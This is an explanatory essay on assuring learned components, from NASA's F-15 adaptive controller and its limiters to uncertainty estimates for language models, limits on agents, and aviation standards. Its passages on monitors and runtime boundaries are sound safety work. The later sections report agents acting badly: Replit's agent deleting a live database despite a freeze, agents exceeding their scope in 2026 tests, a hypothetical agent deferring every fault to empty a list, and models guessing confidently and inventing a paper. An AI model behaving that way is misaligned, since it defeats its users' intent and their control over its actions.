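Novelty was an awkward signal on the F-15, though, because the online-learning network was meant to handle novel conditions. If the software had rejected every unfamiliar input, the network would never have learned about damage to the aircraft. In *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller*, Liu, Cukic and colleagues (2006) therefore looked at how unusual the data were and how long they stayed unusual. Their filter kept brief disturbances out of the Dynamic Cell Structure network and let data from lasting failures through.

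They also gave each of that network's outputs a validity index, a score for how much to trust it. In her thesis, *Validating a neural network-based online adaptive system*, Liu (2005) reported that the index picked out poor fits where data were sparse or learning was inadequate. In *Performance Estimation of a Neural Network-Based Controller*, Schumann and Liu (2006) described both approaches, the validity index for the Dynamic Cell Structure and confidence levels for the later type of network. They also rated individual weights. Liu, Cukic and colleagues expected that no single indicator would be reliable alone, which has turned out to be true of deep networks too.

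### Error bars for a deep network

Schumann has since worked on monitoring deep networks. He and Yuning He study a camera-based network that keeps an uncrewed aircraft on the centreline of a runway in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*. Monitoring is useful partly because other evidence is limited. He, Schumann and Yu write in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* that verification methods for deep networks can often provide only relatively weak guarantees.

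NASA's formula still works in principle. The chemical engineer Kitchin uses the same combination of gradient and Hessian for molecular simulations and neural networks. He notes that most machine-learning software can now calculate both automatically. The obstacle is the size of the Hessian, so engineers approximate it.

A popular approximation, the last-layer Laplace method, treats only the final layer's weights as uncertain. The earlier layers become a fixed calculation that turns an image into a list of features. With 512 features, each output has 513 weights and the matrix A has about 263,000 entries. A laptop can invert this matrix in well under a second. The resulting error bar depends on the assumption that the features are right, so the method has the same weakness as neuron coverage. If the detector never learned about snow, a snowy runway may produce familiar features and a narrow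 error bar.

Another method is to train several networks from different random starting weights and measure how far their answers differ. Such an ensemble often gives better estimates than a single network of the same design, but five networks take five times the computing. The method offers no guarantee, and networks trained on the same images can make the same mistake. In 2022 Taiga Abe and colleagues found that one larger network could often match an ensemble, including on unfamiliar data, which weakens the case for training five.

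### Does 90% mean 90%?

A network's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the network's answers are right. For example, 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence should be correct. Testers usually group answers by confidence, measure the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps to get the expected calibration error.

Developers can often correct poor calibration by dividing the network's raw scores by a single constant chosen on held-out data. This makes all the confidences more or less extreme without changing which answer ranks first. The correction is not guaranteed to work in new conditions. For example, a constant that works in clear weather may be wrong in haze.

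Calibration is also a weak requirement. A detector that is right on 90% of images could report 90% confidence for every image and be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help the pilot tell which images to distrust.

### A guarantee with a condition

Conformal prediction provides what the F-15 tool lacked, an interval with a proven error rate that does not require a normal distribution or even a good network. To put a 95% interval around a runway corner's position, engineers can proceed as follows:

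1. They set aside 99 labelled approaches that played no part in training and choose one image at random from each.
2. They run the detector and record the distance between its estimate and the true corner.
3. They sort the 99 errors and take the 95th smallest, say six pixels.
4. For each new image, they report the estimate together with a circle of six pixels around it.

If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, so the chance that it is among the 95 smallest is at least 95%. In May 2025 Alya Zouzou and colleagues applied conformal prediction to runway detectors, which output a box around the runway instead of a point.

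The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration images and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. A new airport, a new season or a scratched lens can break this assumption, and the guarantee then no longer holds. Jamming a control surface on the F-15, the situation in which NASA wanted a warning, would also break the assumption, because errors recorded before the damage would not reliably predict errors after it.

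The 95% is an average, like a failure rate from testing. If one approach in ten is in low sun, and the circle contains the corner in only half of those but in every other approach, overall coverage is still 95%. Engineers can calibrate separately for low sun if they know it matters and have enough examples.

In 2021 Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès removed the need for exchangeability by adjusting the interval after each result. The interval widens after a miss and narrows slightly after a hit, so the long-run share of misses approaches the target for any data. The method would suit a controller that measures its own error many times a second, but its intervals can miss repeatedly just after a sudden change. It also needs the correct answer soon after each prediction, which a landing aircraft's camera does not supply.

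### Inputs from outside the training data

Out-of-distribution detectors, like the earlier novelty detectors, flag inputs that differ from the training data. They calculate a score for each input, for example from the strength of the network's response or the distance between the input's features and those of the training images. Engineers then set a threshold that accepts, for example, 95% of familiar inputs. This fixes the false-alarm rate at 5% as long as the distribution of familiar inputs doesn't change, but it doesn't limit how many unfamiliar inputs are accepted, because nobody has a representative sample of them.

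In benchmarks, how well a classifier detects unfamiliar pictures depends heavily on how they differ from familiar ones. In 2024 Kai Xu and colleagues adjusted a standard image classifier's internal signals and tested whether its scores separated the two groups. They measured how often the score rated the unfamiliar picture as stranger in a random pair of one familiar and one unfamiliar picture, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The figure was about 97% when the unfamiliar pictures were very different, such as textures, but about 81% when they showed closely related objects outside the classifier's categories. A worn or repainted runway is much closer to the second kind.

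A network can give wrong answers on familiar inputs and may handle strange ones well, so a runway detector needs both an input check and an error bar. For a deep network with one task, NASA's aim and part of its method still apply, the latter through the last-layer version of the formula. But engineers now have to show how well each warning works on their own data, including conditions they deliberately left out of training.

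### Four signals from a language model

A language model can express the same answer in many ways, so it is harder to say what an error bar would measure than it is for a runway corner, which has one position. Researchers mainly use four signals to judge whether an answer should be trusted.

The first is the probability that the model assigns to each token. This can work well for multiple-choice questions, because the probability of the letter "B" is the probability of one answer. In free text, a low probability may only mean that several wordings were equally good. When a model writes out its reasoning first, that text usually already contains the final answer, so the answer's probability is close to 100% even if the reasoning was wrong. Many providers also don't reveal these probabilities.

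The model can also state its confidence in words or as a percentage. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from 2025, tests how well this confidence matches accuracy. GPT-4o answered 2.7% of the questions correctly with a calibration error of 89 percentage points, and GPT-5 later answered about 25% correctly with an error of about 50 points. These errors are probably larger than they would be in ordinary use, because the organisers dropped questions that leading models had answered correctly. Still, a mechanic most needs a warning when the question is hard, and on these hard questions the models' stated confidence was far too high.

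A third method compares repeated answers. In 2024 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues introduced semantic entropy, which works as follows:

1. The tester asks the same question several times with random sampling switched on.
2. A second model groups the answers by meaning, putting two in the same group if each implies the other.
3. The tester calculates −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i.

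Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning. If a mechanic asks whether a cracked bracket can wait until Friday, and seven of ten answers mean "replace it now" while three mean "it can wait", the entropy is 0.61. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, and ten different meanings give 2.3. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for a version that treated every wording as a different answer. Those models are now old, but the method's main limitation doesn't depend on the model. If the training data contain a common error, all ten answers may repeat it, and the entropy will then be zero. Sampling ten answers also takes about ten times as much computing as sampling one.

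The fourth signal is a refusal to answer. Developers can train a model to write "I don't know" when it is likely to be wrong, which spares the user from interpreting a percentage. Anthropic's interpretability work of March 2025 suggests how this can fail. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers found internal activity that favoured declining to answer by default, and found that familiar names suppressed this activity. When they asked for a paper by a well-known AI researcher, the model recognised the name and named a famous paper that he had not written. Like a novelty detector, this mechanism responded to whether the subject was familiar, which is a poor guide to whether the answer was right.

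### What later training does to confidence

OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's token probabilities were almost perfectly calibrated on part of a multiple-choice exam after the first stage of training, with an expected calibration error of 0.007. After later training on feedback, the error was 0.074. The first stage rewards accurate probabilities for the next token, because the training loss penalises misplaced confidence. Later stages reward answers that raters prefer or that a program marks as correct, so a lucky guess can receive the same reward as an answer based on knowledge.

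Developers can change the reward. In July 2025 Mehul Damani and colleagues had a model give each answer with a confidence q between 0 and 1. It scored 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared gap between q and that score. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

This is highest when q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by reporting its real chance of being right, and still gains by being right more often. On questions that require combining several facts, calibration error was 0.37 after ordinary correct-or-incorrect training and 0.03 after training with the new reward, with nearly the same accuracy. The improvement was smaller on other kinds of question.

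Training a model to reason can make it worse at abstaining, or declining to answer, when it should. In June 2025, Polina Kirichenko and colleagues published AbstentionBench, a benchmark of 20 datasets with questions that have no known answer, rest on a false premise or leave out necessary information. Across the models they compared, training for reasoning reduced appropriate abstention by 24% on average. It did so even in mathematics and science, where developers had trained the models most intensively.

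In September 2025, OpenAI partly blamed this problem on how tests are scored. Most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so developers who want high scores have a reason to train models that guess. OpenAI illustrated the effect with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Result on SimpleQA | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
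| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined to answer | 1% | 52% |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate overall than GPT-5-thinking-mini, but GPT-5-thinking-mini was right on 46% of the questions it answered, compared with 24% for o4-mini. OpenAI's researchers proposed telling the model how confident it must be before answering. If the threshold is t, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At a threshold of 75%, it loses three points, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

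AA-Omniscience, a 6,000-question test that Artificial Analysis released in November 2025, follows a similar principle by subtracting a point for each wrong answer. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy that month, 53%, but it gave a wrong answer instead of declining on 88% of the questions it did not answer correctly. In February 2026 its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, cut that rate to about 50% with similar accuracy. The same month GLM-5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reduced its predecessor's rate by 56 percentage points, mostly by declining more often. Two versions of a model can therefore differ more in how often they decline instead of answering wrongly than in their accuracy.

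For a narrow use, an airline can do better than rely on any of these signals alone. If its model gives a probability for each of 20 maintenance categories, the airline can apply conformal prediction to 999 of its own labelled reports, finding the threshold that the correct category's probability meets in 950 of them. For each new report, the software keeps every category that reaches the threshold, and the correct one will be among them at least 95% of the time. Reports with one category left can go straight through, and a mechanic can look at the others. The airline has to repeat this work if the model or the reports change. The guarantee also covers all reports together, so the error rate among single-category reports may be higher than 5%. No similar guarantee is available for open-ended advice about the bracket, because there is no list of possible answers to choose from.

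### Accurate answers and unwanted actions

All these methods estimate whether an output is correct, not whether the resulting action is acceptable. The two were nearly the same for the F-15's pre-trained network, because its error limit was based on how much error the controller could tolerate.

Gupta and colleagues still used the confidence tool only to assess the network. They assessed handling separately, by applying the military's numerical criteria to the aircraft's response to the stick. In their simulations, the network reduced the aircraft's lurch after some canard failures but made no visible difference to how the aircraft responded to the pilot's next commands. A narrow confidence band was evidence that the network had settled, but the engineers still had to find out whether the aircraft was pleasant or even safe to fly.

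An agent can correctly predict the result of its actions and still do something the user didn't want. Suppose an airline asks an agent to clear the list of open faults before morning, and the agent marks every fault as deferred. It might predict with 99% confidence that the list will be empty, and be right, even though nobody wanted the faults deferred. Raising the confidence threshold would not help, because the threshold applies only to the agent's confidence that the list will be empty.

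In a similar real case in July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a freeze in which he had told it to change nothing. The command worked, and an estimate of its chance of success would have been high and accurate, but the customer needed to know whether the agent had permission to run it.

Developers could also train a model to estimate the chance that the user would approve of an action. This is an ordinary prediction problem, so calibration and conformal methods apply if there are records of what users approved. Records are scarce for some of the most important actions, such as deleting a database, because few users have ever had to approve them. Users also come to approve actions out of habit. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions,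 while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Approval given in advance for a whole session doesn't show whether the user would approve of each action in it.

The agent can ask its user instead. In the same study, on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. That is encouraging, but the count doesn't show whether it asked before the steps its user would have refused. Testers can plant such steps in a task and check whether the agent pauses at them, much as NASA injected a failure and watched the band.

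## Does limiting a model's authority still keep the system safe?

An agent that stops to ask is useful only if it stops before the right steps. NASA's engineers assumed that the F-15's learning network could send a dangerous command at any moment. Instead of relying on the network to stop itself, they designed the rest of the control system so that such a command would do little harm.

### Layers of protection on the F-15

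The learning networks ran on one research processor, while the control laws ran on four redundant channels. The team worried most about a hardover, a command that suddenly drives a control surface to one extreme and holds it there. *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results* (Burken and Larson, 2009) lists the working assumption that the processor's signals could cause a hardover at any time.

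The pilots also required that any jolt from the network disengaging in steady flight not exceed 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways. For the 2006 flights, the engineers limited the predicted load on the airframe to 70% of the design limit load, the greatest load the structure is expected to meet in service. They raised the limit to 80% for later flights.

Besides capping the weights and clipping out-of-range values, the team added three protections:

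- **An envelope monitor.** It disengaged the network if the aircraft left a list of limits, such as an angle of attack between −4 and 12 degrees or a speed between Mach 0.55 and 0.95.
- **A limiter on the network's commands.** It ran on the redundant flight computers, outside the research processor.
- **The pilot.** Engaging the network with a simulated failure took up to 14 switch and button presses, and the control room cleared and confirmed each selection. The pilot had three ways to disengage it.

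After a monitor tripped, the software faded back to the conventional control laws over one second. The monitors took nearly all their inputs from redundant sources, so a single bad sensor was unlikely to cause a monitoring error. The flight computers also compared a checksum of the limiter's settings across all four channels and locked out the research mode if the values differed.

The envelope monitor alone was not enough. When Larson and colleagues simulated a hardover that pitched the nose up, the monitor disengaged the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a similar roll test, the sideways acceleration never reached its limit, so the monitor never disengaged the network, even though the response was unacceptable.

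### The floating limiter

The engineers therefore added a limiter that checked the command itself instead of waiting for the aircraft to respond. Each network's output was a requested angular acceleration, so the limiter had one number to check for each of roll, pitch and yaw:

1. When the pilot engages the network, the software places a window around its current command.
2. The software compares each new command with the window, 80 times a second. A command inside the window passes through unchanged, however fast it moves.
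3. The window drifts towards the command at a much slower rate. A large but gradual correction can therefore get through, such as the one needed to rebalance a damaged aircraft.
4. If the command reaches the edge of the window, the software holds it there, signals the network to stop learning and starts a timer.
5. If the command stays at the edge until the timer runs out, the software disengages the network.
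6. If the command passes a fixed outer limit, the software disengages the network immediately.

For pitch, the window setting was 52 degrees per second squared, the outer limit was 300, and the timer ran for a tenth of a second. If a fault made the pitch command jump from 0 to 200, the software would hold it at the edge of the window, at about 52 or less, and disengage the network eight updates later. In that time, the network could command a change in pitch rate of at most about 5 degrees per second.

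This limiter reduced the peak in the simulated hardover from 10.5 g to about 2.3 g. In another simulation, with the canards set to make the aircraft less stable, the peak was 2.5 g with the limiter. Without it, the peak was 11 g and the load on the forward fuselage rose to more than twice the design limit. The engineers repeated such tests with the hardover starting at every half-second of a manoeuvre, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs.

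The limiter's settings were hard to choose because a tight limiter suits a healthy aircraft but blocks the large commands that the network needs after a failure. The engineers used a slow drift rate before the failure, a faster one for the first three seconds after it, and a third rate after that. For pitch, with half of the tailplane frozen at its trim position, these rates were 1, 50 and 90 degrees per second cubed.

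The team also chose separate rates for each type and size of simulated failure. It knew which failure to expect because it had selected them, but real damage isn't identified in advance. The second-generation network was supposed to work without any information about what had broken, but its limiter, at least as tuned for these flights, depended on that information.

### What happened in flight

Bomben and colleagues reported that normal flying caused no false disengagements in the 2006 flights, but that aggressive flying tripped the limiter a few times. By April 2009, Burken and Larson had counted 14 disengagements caused by the limiter, but they did not say how many were false alarms.

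The disengagements that pilots triggered on purpose were mild, even during hard turns and rolls. In case one was rough, the pilots flew formation farther from the other aircraft than usual. The engineers also ruled out larger simulated failures, because a sudden return to the conventional controls could have jolted the aircraft too much. The fallback therefore limited how much damage the team could simulate when testing the network, although the network was built to handle severe damage.

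The limiter did not prevent oscillation. With half of the tailplane frozen, pulling the stick produced more roll than pitch. In *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007) reported that the network generally improved the pitch response to this failure, but the pilots tended to set off a roll oscillation. For precise formation flying with the surface frozen at trim, the average pilot rating worsened from 4 without the network to 5 with it, and one pilot's rating went from 4 to 7.

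In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues traced the oscillation partly to a delay of four or five updates, or about 50 to 60 milliseconds, between the network and the flight computers. Whenever the pilot moved the stick, the delay created an error that learning could not remove. One network input closely followed this error, so its weight kept growing. The larger weight made the aircraft oscillate, which increased the error and made the weight grow faster. The team removed that input and made other changes in the next version, and Burken and colleagues reported that it performed significantly better in flight.

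The limiter was little help here because a command can swing back and forth inside the window, where the software allows it to move at full speed. The limiter protected the structure and the pilot from violent commands, but it did not stop the network from making the aircraft unpleasant to fly.

The engineers also wanted a monitor that would calculate structural loads on board. Their model predicted 45 loads but needed more memory than the flight processor had. Bomben and colleagues concluded that it would not have been accurate enough anyway, because the team had to adjust its limits after comparing them with flight measurements. But Burken and Larson's 2009 slides list a loads monitor covering 40 locations, so it is unclear whether one ever flew.

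According to the same slides, the project tried to prove stability with Lyapunov methods, but the result was "not conclusive". Other papers from the project cite a Lyapunov proof that the error and the weights stay bounded, but a bound can be too large to be useful. Burken and Larson concluded that verification for this project had been reduced to limiting the size of the signals from the research processor.

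### Monitor, switch and fallback

Engineers now call this design runtime assurance. A verified monitor checks the learned component, and a switching rule determines when a simpler controller takes over. This worked on the F-15 because the network's output was three numbers, a dangerous command became apparent within a fraction of a second, and the conventional control laws were ready to fly the aircraft.

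The switching rule has to leave enough time for the fallback to work. Suppose a learned controller drives a cart along a track towards a barrier, and the fallback is full braking. The monitor has to switch while the remaining distance is still at least

vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)² ÷ 2b + e

Here v is the speed, τ is the delay before the brakes take hold, a is the greatest acceleration the learned controller could command during that delay, b is the braking rate, and e is the possible error in the measured distance. The first two terms give the distance covered during the delay, and the third gives the braking distance.

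At 20 metres per second, with a half-second delay, acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, braking of 5 metres per second squared and a measurement error of 2 metres, the terms add up to 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 + 2, or about 56 metres.

| Speed | Track | Braking rate | Switch with at least this distance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | Dry | 5 m/s² | 57 m |
| 40 m/s | Dry | 5 m/s² | 191 m |
| 20 m/s | Wet | 2.5 m/s² | 101 m |

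If the monitor does not intervene until 50 metres are left on the dry track, the cart can hit the barrier at 6.6 metres per second. The F-15's envelope monitor had the same flaw at 6 g, because it responded to the aircraft's current state without allowing for where momentum would take the aircraft.

The fallback's own performance matters just as much. A monitor set for the dry track would switch to the fallback at 57 metres in the wet too, and the cart could still reach the barrier at about 14 metres per second. Always switching at 101 metres would be safe in both conditions, but on dry days it would interrupt the learned controller 44 metres earlier than necessary, and people tend to turn off a system that interrupts too often.

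The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, in service on the F-16 since 2014, does a three-dimensional version of this calculation. It repeatedly predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre, compares that path with stored terrain data, and takes over only when almost no safety margin is left. It takes over from a human pilot rather than a neural network, but the problem of deciding when to switch is the same.

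ASTM International turned the approach into a standard practice, F3269, in 2017. The first edition covered unmanned aircraft, and a 2021 revision extended it to aircraft systems in general. Under the standard, engineers may leave a complex function unverified by the usual methods if a verified monitor and recovery function keep the aircraft safe if the complex function fails. Engineers still have to choose the limits and show that the recovery works from every state in which the monitor might trigger it.

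### Flight tests with learned components

Darren Cofer and colleagues applied the 2017 edition to a network that uses a camera to steer a taxiing aircraft. In 2020 they reported that several different monitors, together with a verified fallback, kept the system safe even when the network was defective. In 2022 they described a flight test of a collision-avoidance network inside a runtime assurance architecture.

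The best-known recent tests used the X-62A, a modified F-16. In September 2023, machine-learning software flew it in close-range mock combat against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA, the US defence research agency that ran the programme, reported that the safety pilots on board never had to take over during the dogfights. The team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights. Making so many changes would be very hard without a way to disengage the new software, because the team would have to trust each change completely before take-off.

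These 21 flights are weak evidence of how often the software fails. Even if nobody had needed to intervene on any of them, the failure rate could plausibly have been as high as 13% per flight, and the software kept changing between flights. The flights are better evidence that pilots can safely test an unproven component when they can take over immediately.

### A table that corrects the network

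The safety nets that Christensen and colleagues studied in August 2026 use a stored list of corrections to override the network's known mistakes. Engineers find every mistake in advance, so the system doesn't have to detect any in flight. The software checks the list first and runs the network only if the aircraft's current state is not on it.

| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
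| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| States checked | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Correct without the list | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Corrections stored | About 7,500 | About 810,000 |
| Total size | 4.8 MiB | 223 MiB |

A less accurate network makes the list longer but doesn't change the final advisories. In the vertical system, the list takes up 99.4% of the memory. Each answer took less than 50 microseconds on a workstation processor, which is fast enough because collision-avoidance systems update about once a second.

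The software switches to the list without a recovery manoeuvre or a jolt, so this protection is much stronger than the F-15's limiter. The study argues that checking every state also replaces the generalisation bound that EASA asks for, because it reduces the generalisation gap to zero.

The guarantee still doesn't cover the gaps between the grid points. Mathieu Damour and colleagues published an earlier version of the method in 2021 that covered these gaps by checking whole boxes of states, but only for one time to closest approach and one pair of aircraft speeds.

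Scale also limits the method. The horizontal system fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full system would have about 1.2 billion states in each partition, compared with 53,792 in theirs. At the same error rate, each partition would need more than four million corrections. The method suits only functions whose correct answers are already in a table of manageable size.

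### When the monitor needs the camera too

NASA's method still applies to a deep network that outputs a few control commands, because those commands can pass through a limiter like the F-15's. The limiter doesn't depend on the number of weights, so it works just as well for a network with a billion of them.

Perception is different because a wrong answer can produce ordinary commands. In July 2017 the crew of Air Canada flight 759 mistook a taxiway at San Francisco for their runway. They came down to about 60 feet above the ground, over airliners waiting to take off, before climbing away. A runway detector could make the same mistake. The approach would be smooth and the accelerations small, so a limiter on the commands would not intervene.

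To catch the error, the monitor needs the runway's actual position. If it computes that position from the same camera image, it may fail along with the detector. A second network trained on similar images has the same weakness. So does using low confidence as the trigger, because the detector can mistake a taxiway for a runway with high confidence.

Satellite positioning and a map of surveyed runways would give the monitor a separate way to check the runway's location. It could then reject a detected runway that lies 50 metres from the surveyed one, even if the satellite position was not accurate enough for landing. This check would not work if the satellite signal failed, but the camera may have been fitted for that situation. Engineers could require the aircraft to abandon the approach when the signal is lost, but the camera would then be much less useful.

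An aircraft approaching a runway at least has a familiar fallback, which is to climb away and try again. This works from most points on the approach but gets harder close to the ground, so the monitor has to detect the error early. Engineers can still aim to limit a deep perception network's authority, but they need an independent source of information, which the F-15's command limiter did not require.

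### Limits on an agent

A general-purpose agent seldom meets any of the F-15's three conditions. Its actions are text, code and messages instead of three numbers. Harm may appear days later, when the wrong part arrives or a mechanic acts on a bad instruction. Often no simpler system is ready to take over the task.

Developers can still restrict an agent from outside. Suppose an airline uses one to order parts and schedule repairs.

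| Protection on the F-15 | Counterpart for the agent | Where the counterpart is weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Outer limit on each command | Permissions for certain tools, accounts and amounts | An order within the limit can still be for the wrong part |
| Limit on sustained rapid change | A cap on actions or spending per hour | Many small actions can add up |
| Separate research processor | Isolation from other computers and networks | The agent needs some connections to do its work |
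| Pilot's disengagement controls | Human approval, or a way to stop the agent | The approver reads a request and may not see its effects |
| Return to the conventional control laws | Staff take over the task | Nobody can recall a message that a supplier has acted on |

Small permitted actions can add up quickly. If the agent may spend up to $5,000 per order and places an order every ten minutes, it can spend $720,000 in a day without exceeding the per-order limit. The floating limiter deliberately allowed large changes if they happened slowly, but a fixed outer limit capped the total change. The airline needs a daily spending limit for the same reason.

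A person approving an agent's actions is slower than the F-15's pilot. If the agent takes 200 actions an hour and a careful review of each takes 30 seconds, reviewing one hour of work takes 100 minutes. The airline could require approval only for serious actions, but ordinary software would then have to identify those actions correctly.

Stopping the agent may not be safe either. If it stops halfway through moving maintenance records to a new system, some records may exist in both places and others in neither. The airline can restore some of the missing conditions through design. It can have the agent work on a copy of the records, which staff can discard if something goes wrong. It can also hold outgoing orders for an hour so that a monitor can check them before they take effect.

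Agents do not always stay within their limits. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in July and August 2026 that some of their agents had exceeded their authorised scope during tests and entered other organisations' systems.

### How much the boundary has to carry

There is a good case that bounded authority is the most transferable idea in the F-15 work. The team could not prove that learning would be stable, and the network did make the aircraft oscillate, yet pilots flew it repeatedly and returned to the conventional controls when they needed to. None of this required the engineers to understand what the weights meant, and the methods that did require it have held up much less well.

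The opposing view is that limiting a model's authority makes safety depend entirely on the boundary, which is itself hard to verify. The F-15 work also supports this view, since even a boundary around three numbers was hard to get right. The envelope monitor let a simulated aircraft reach 10.5 g. The team then added a limiter that needed separate settings for each failure, and engineers tuned these in a simulator against a loads model they knew to be imperfect. Bomben and colleagues wrote that the amount of tuning the whole design needed contradicted the promise of robustness to unforeseen failures.

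Limiting a model's authority keeps the system safe only from harms that engineers can define in terms a program at the boundary can check. On the F-15, a harmful command was one that moved too far in one direction for too long, and a program could measure that. For an agent, a program can check the price of an order or the account it comes from, but not whether the advice in a message is sound. Limits can therefore still protect against the harms that engineers have defined, though agents need new methods. For other harms, the airline must still rely on the model's own behaviour or not give the model that work.

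If the airline lets its agent draft orders but not send them, its programmers can test that limit fairly easily, because they only have to show that no order goes out without a buyer's approval. But the buyer then has to read every order.

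## How much of the NASA process survives in current standards and safety cases?

A rule that a buyer must approve every order protects the airline only if someone writes the rule down, tests it, and retests it whenever the software changes. Much of Mackall and colleagues' 2002 report covers routine work like this. Little of that work depended on the size of the network, so it was more likely to last than the checks on the weights.

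### Adding the network to an ordinary project

The advice began with the contract. A customer had to confirm that a supplier of adaptive software could meet the requirements, and both sides had to agree on acceptance criteria and a procedure for changes. The project then needed neural-network experts and test engineers who had worked on safety-critical systems containing networks. Mackall and colleagues suggested that a group separate from the main developers might also have to build its own checking tools, such as a simulator of the network.

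At each later stage, engineers added the network to an existing project document or test. For example, integration tests had to cover the point where the F-15's software compared its in-flight estimates of the aircraft's coefficients with the pre-trained network's values. If the two arrived in different forms, the comparison could produce wrong coefficients even though both programs worked correctly.

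Mackall and colleagues wanted most descriptions of the network to go into the project's standard documents, with a peer review for anything unusual. They also foresaw that the usual tools for tracking requirements might have no way to store one kind of evidence, the graphs that engineers often used to judge a network. They suggested storing the graphics viewer with each graph file so that a reviewer could still open it years later. A team that tests a language model today has a similar problem, because a score is hard to check later without the test software, the prompts and the exact model version.

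The independent body in NASA's draft rules repeated these checks but skipped the informal testing. Once the developers had shown that the software was ready, the independent body could run the official acceptance test, which the project might run only once. Mackall and colleagues included the subject partly because it could affect budgets.

### An aviation standard still in draft

Aviation has had no finished standard for learned components to replace this advice. A joint committee of two industry standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has been preparing one since 2019, called ARP6983/ED-324. The committee first published *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), an analysis of the gaps in existing standards. Those standards are based on the assumptions that people design software from their knowledge of the task and that other people can read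 the design, and neither assumption holds for a trained network.

The draft has moved slowly. A first ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for a meeting with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). That August, the committee also invited comments from non-members (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). At the time, it hoped to publish in June 2026, but the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives a target of 31 December 2026.

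The first issue covers only supervised learning, in which developers supply the correct answers, and it forbids learning after deployment. Aviation ranks software by criticality from Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to Level E, where it has no effect on safety. Engineers must first assess the hazards in the usual way, and they can't use the document if the result is Level A or B.

The draft would exclude the F-15's online-learning networks. The pre-trained network would not fit easily either, because it fed a flight-control system, and on a passenger aircraft a serious fault there would probably rate above Level C unless the rest of the system contained it. A language model trained by reinforcement learning would not be covered before a second issue. EUROCAE expects a preparatory report on reinforcement learning in June 2027.

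*What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* (Military & Aerospace Electronics) describes EASA and the FAA as still developing guidance. EASA published the second issue of its concept paper, which is guidance for applicants, in March 2024 and followed it with the November 2025 rule proposal. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency was moving towards requirements for particular parts of aviation. The FAA published a roadmap in July 2024.

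| Document | Status | Kinds of learning | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARP6983 / ED-324, first issue | Draft, due 31 December 2026 | Supervised, with no learning in service | Failure effects up to Level C |
| EASA concept paper, second issue | Guidance from March 2024 | Supervised and unsupervised, with no learning in service | Systems that assist people or share tasks with them |
| FAA roadmap | Plan from July 2024 | Separates systems that have finished learning from those that are still learning | Lower-risk uses first |

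Learned components may also get a permitted failure rate, which ordinary software never had. Engineers assign failure rates to hardware, but they assign software only a required level of rigour, because the software standards deliberately avoid failure probabilities. Pai expects regulators to demand both a failure rate and a level of rigour for a learned component. The committee's slides also suggest this. SAE International and EUROCAE treat a deployed model as either "correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified", but they also equate safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds, so a sign detector that misses one image in ten could count as correct.

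### From a V to a W

Engineers traditionally draw an aircraft project as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to design to code, then up the right side, testing each level against the one opposite. In 2002 this suited networks poorly, and Mackall and colleagues compared their own process to building a series of prototypes. EASA's W-shaped process gives that loop a place of its own, by adding a V for learning before the V for implementation:

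1. Engineers write the requirements and the conditions of use.
2. They collect the data and check them.
3. They train the model.
4. They verify the trained model on separate data. This is the middle peak of the W.
5. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer.
6. They verify the converted model and integrate it with the rest of the system.
7. They confirm that the result meets the original requirements, and that the data and training followed the plan.

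Step 5 complicates NASA's check that no weight changed during loading. The F-15's computer stored the weights much as training had left them, so engineers could compare files. Modern accelerator chips often use less precise numbers. The chip design used in *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues, 2025) stores each weight as an 8-bit integer, which has only 256 possible values, so the conversion deliberately changes nearly every weight. Engineers can still compare files after the conversion, but to check the conversion itself they have to compare the outputs of the original and converted models.

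The conversion software is another difficulty. Faure-Gignoux and colleagues found that the chip's usual compiler rearranges a model so many times that engineers struggle to trace the result. They wrote a simpler compiler that saves an inspectable file after each step, and used it to run LeNet-5, a digit-reading network from the 1990s, in a simulator. LeNet-5 has about 60,000 parameters and would have fitted in the F-15's program memory. Their early results suggest that the simpler compiler could handle larger networks.

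### Fitting a deep network into the old rules

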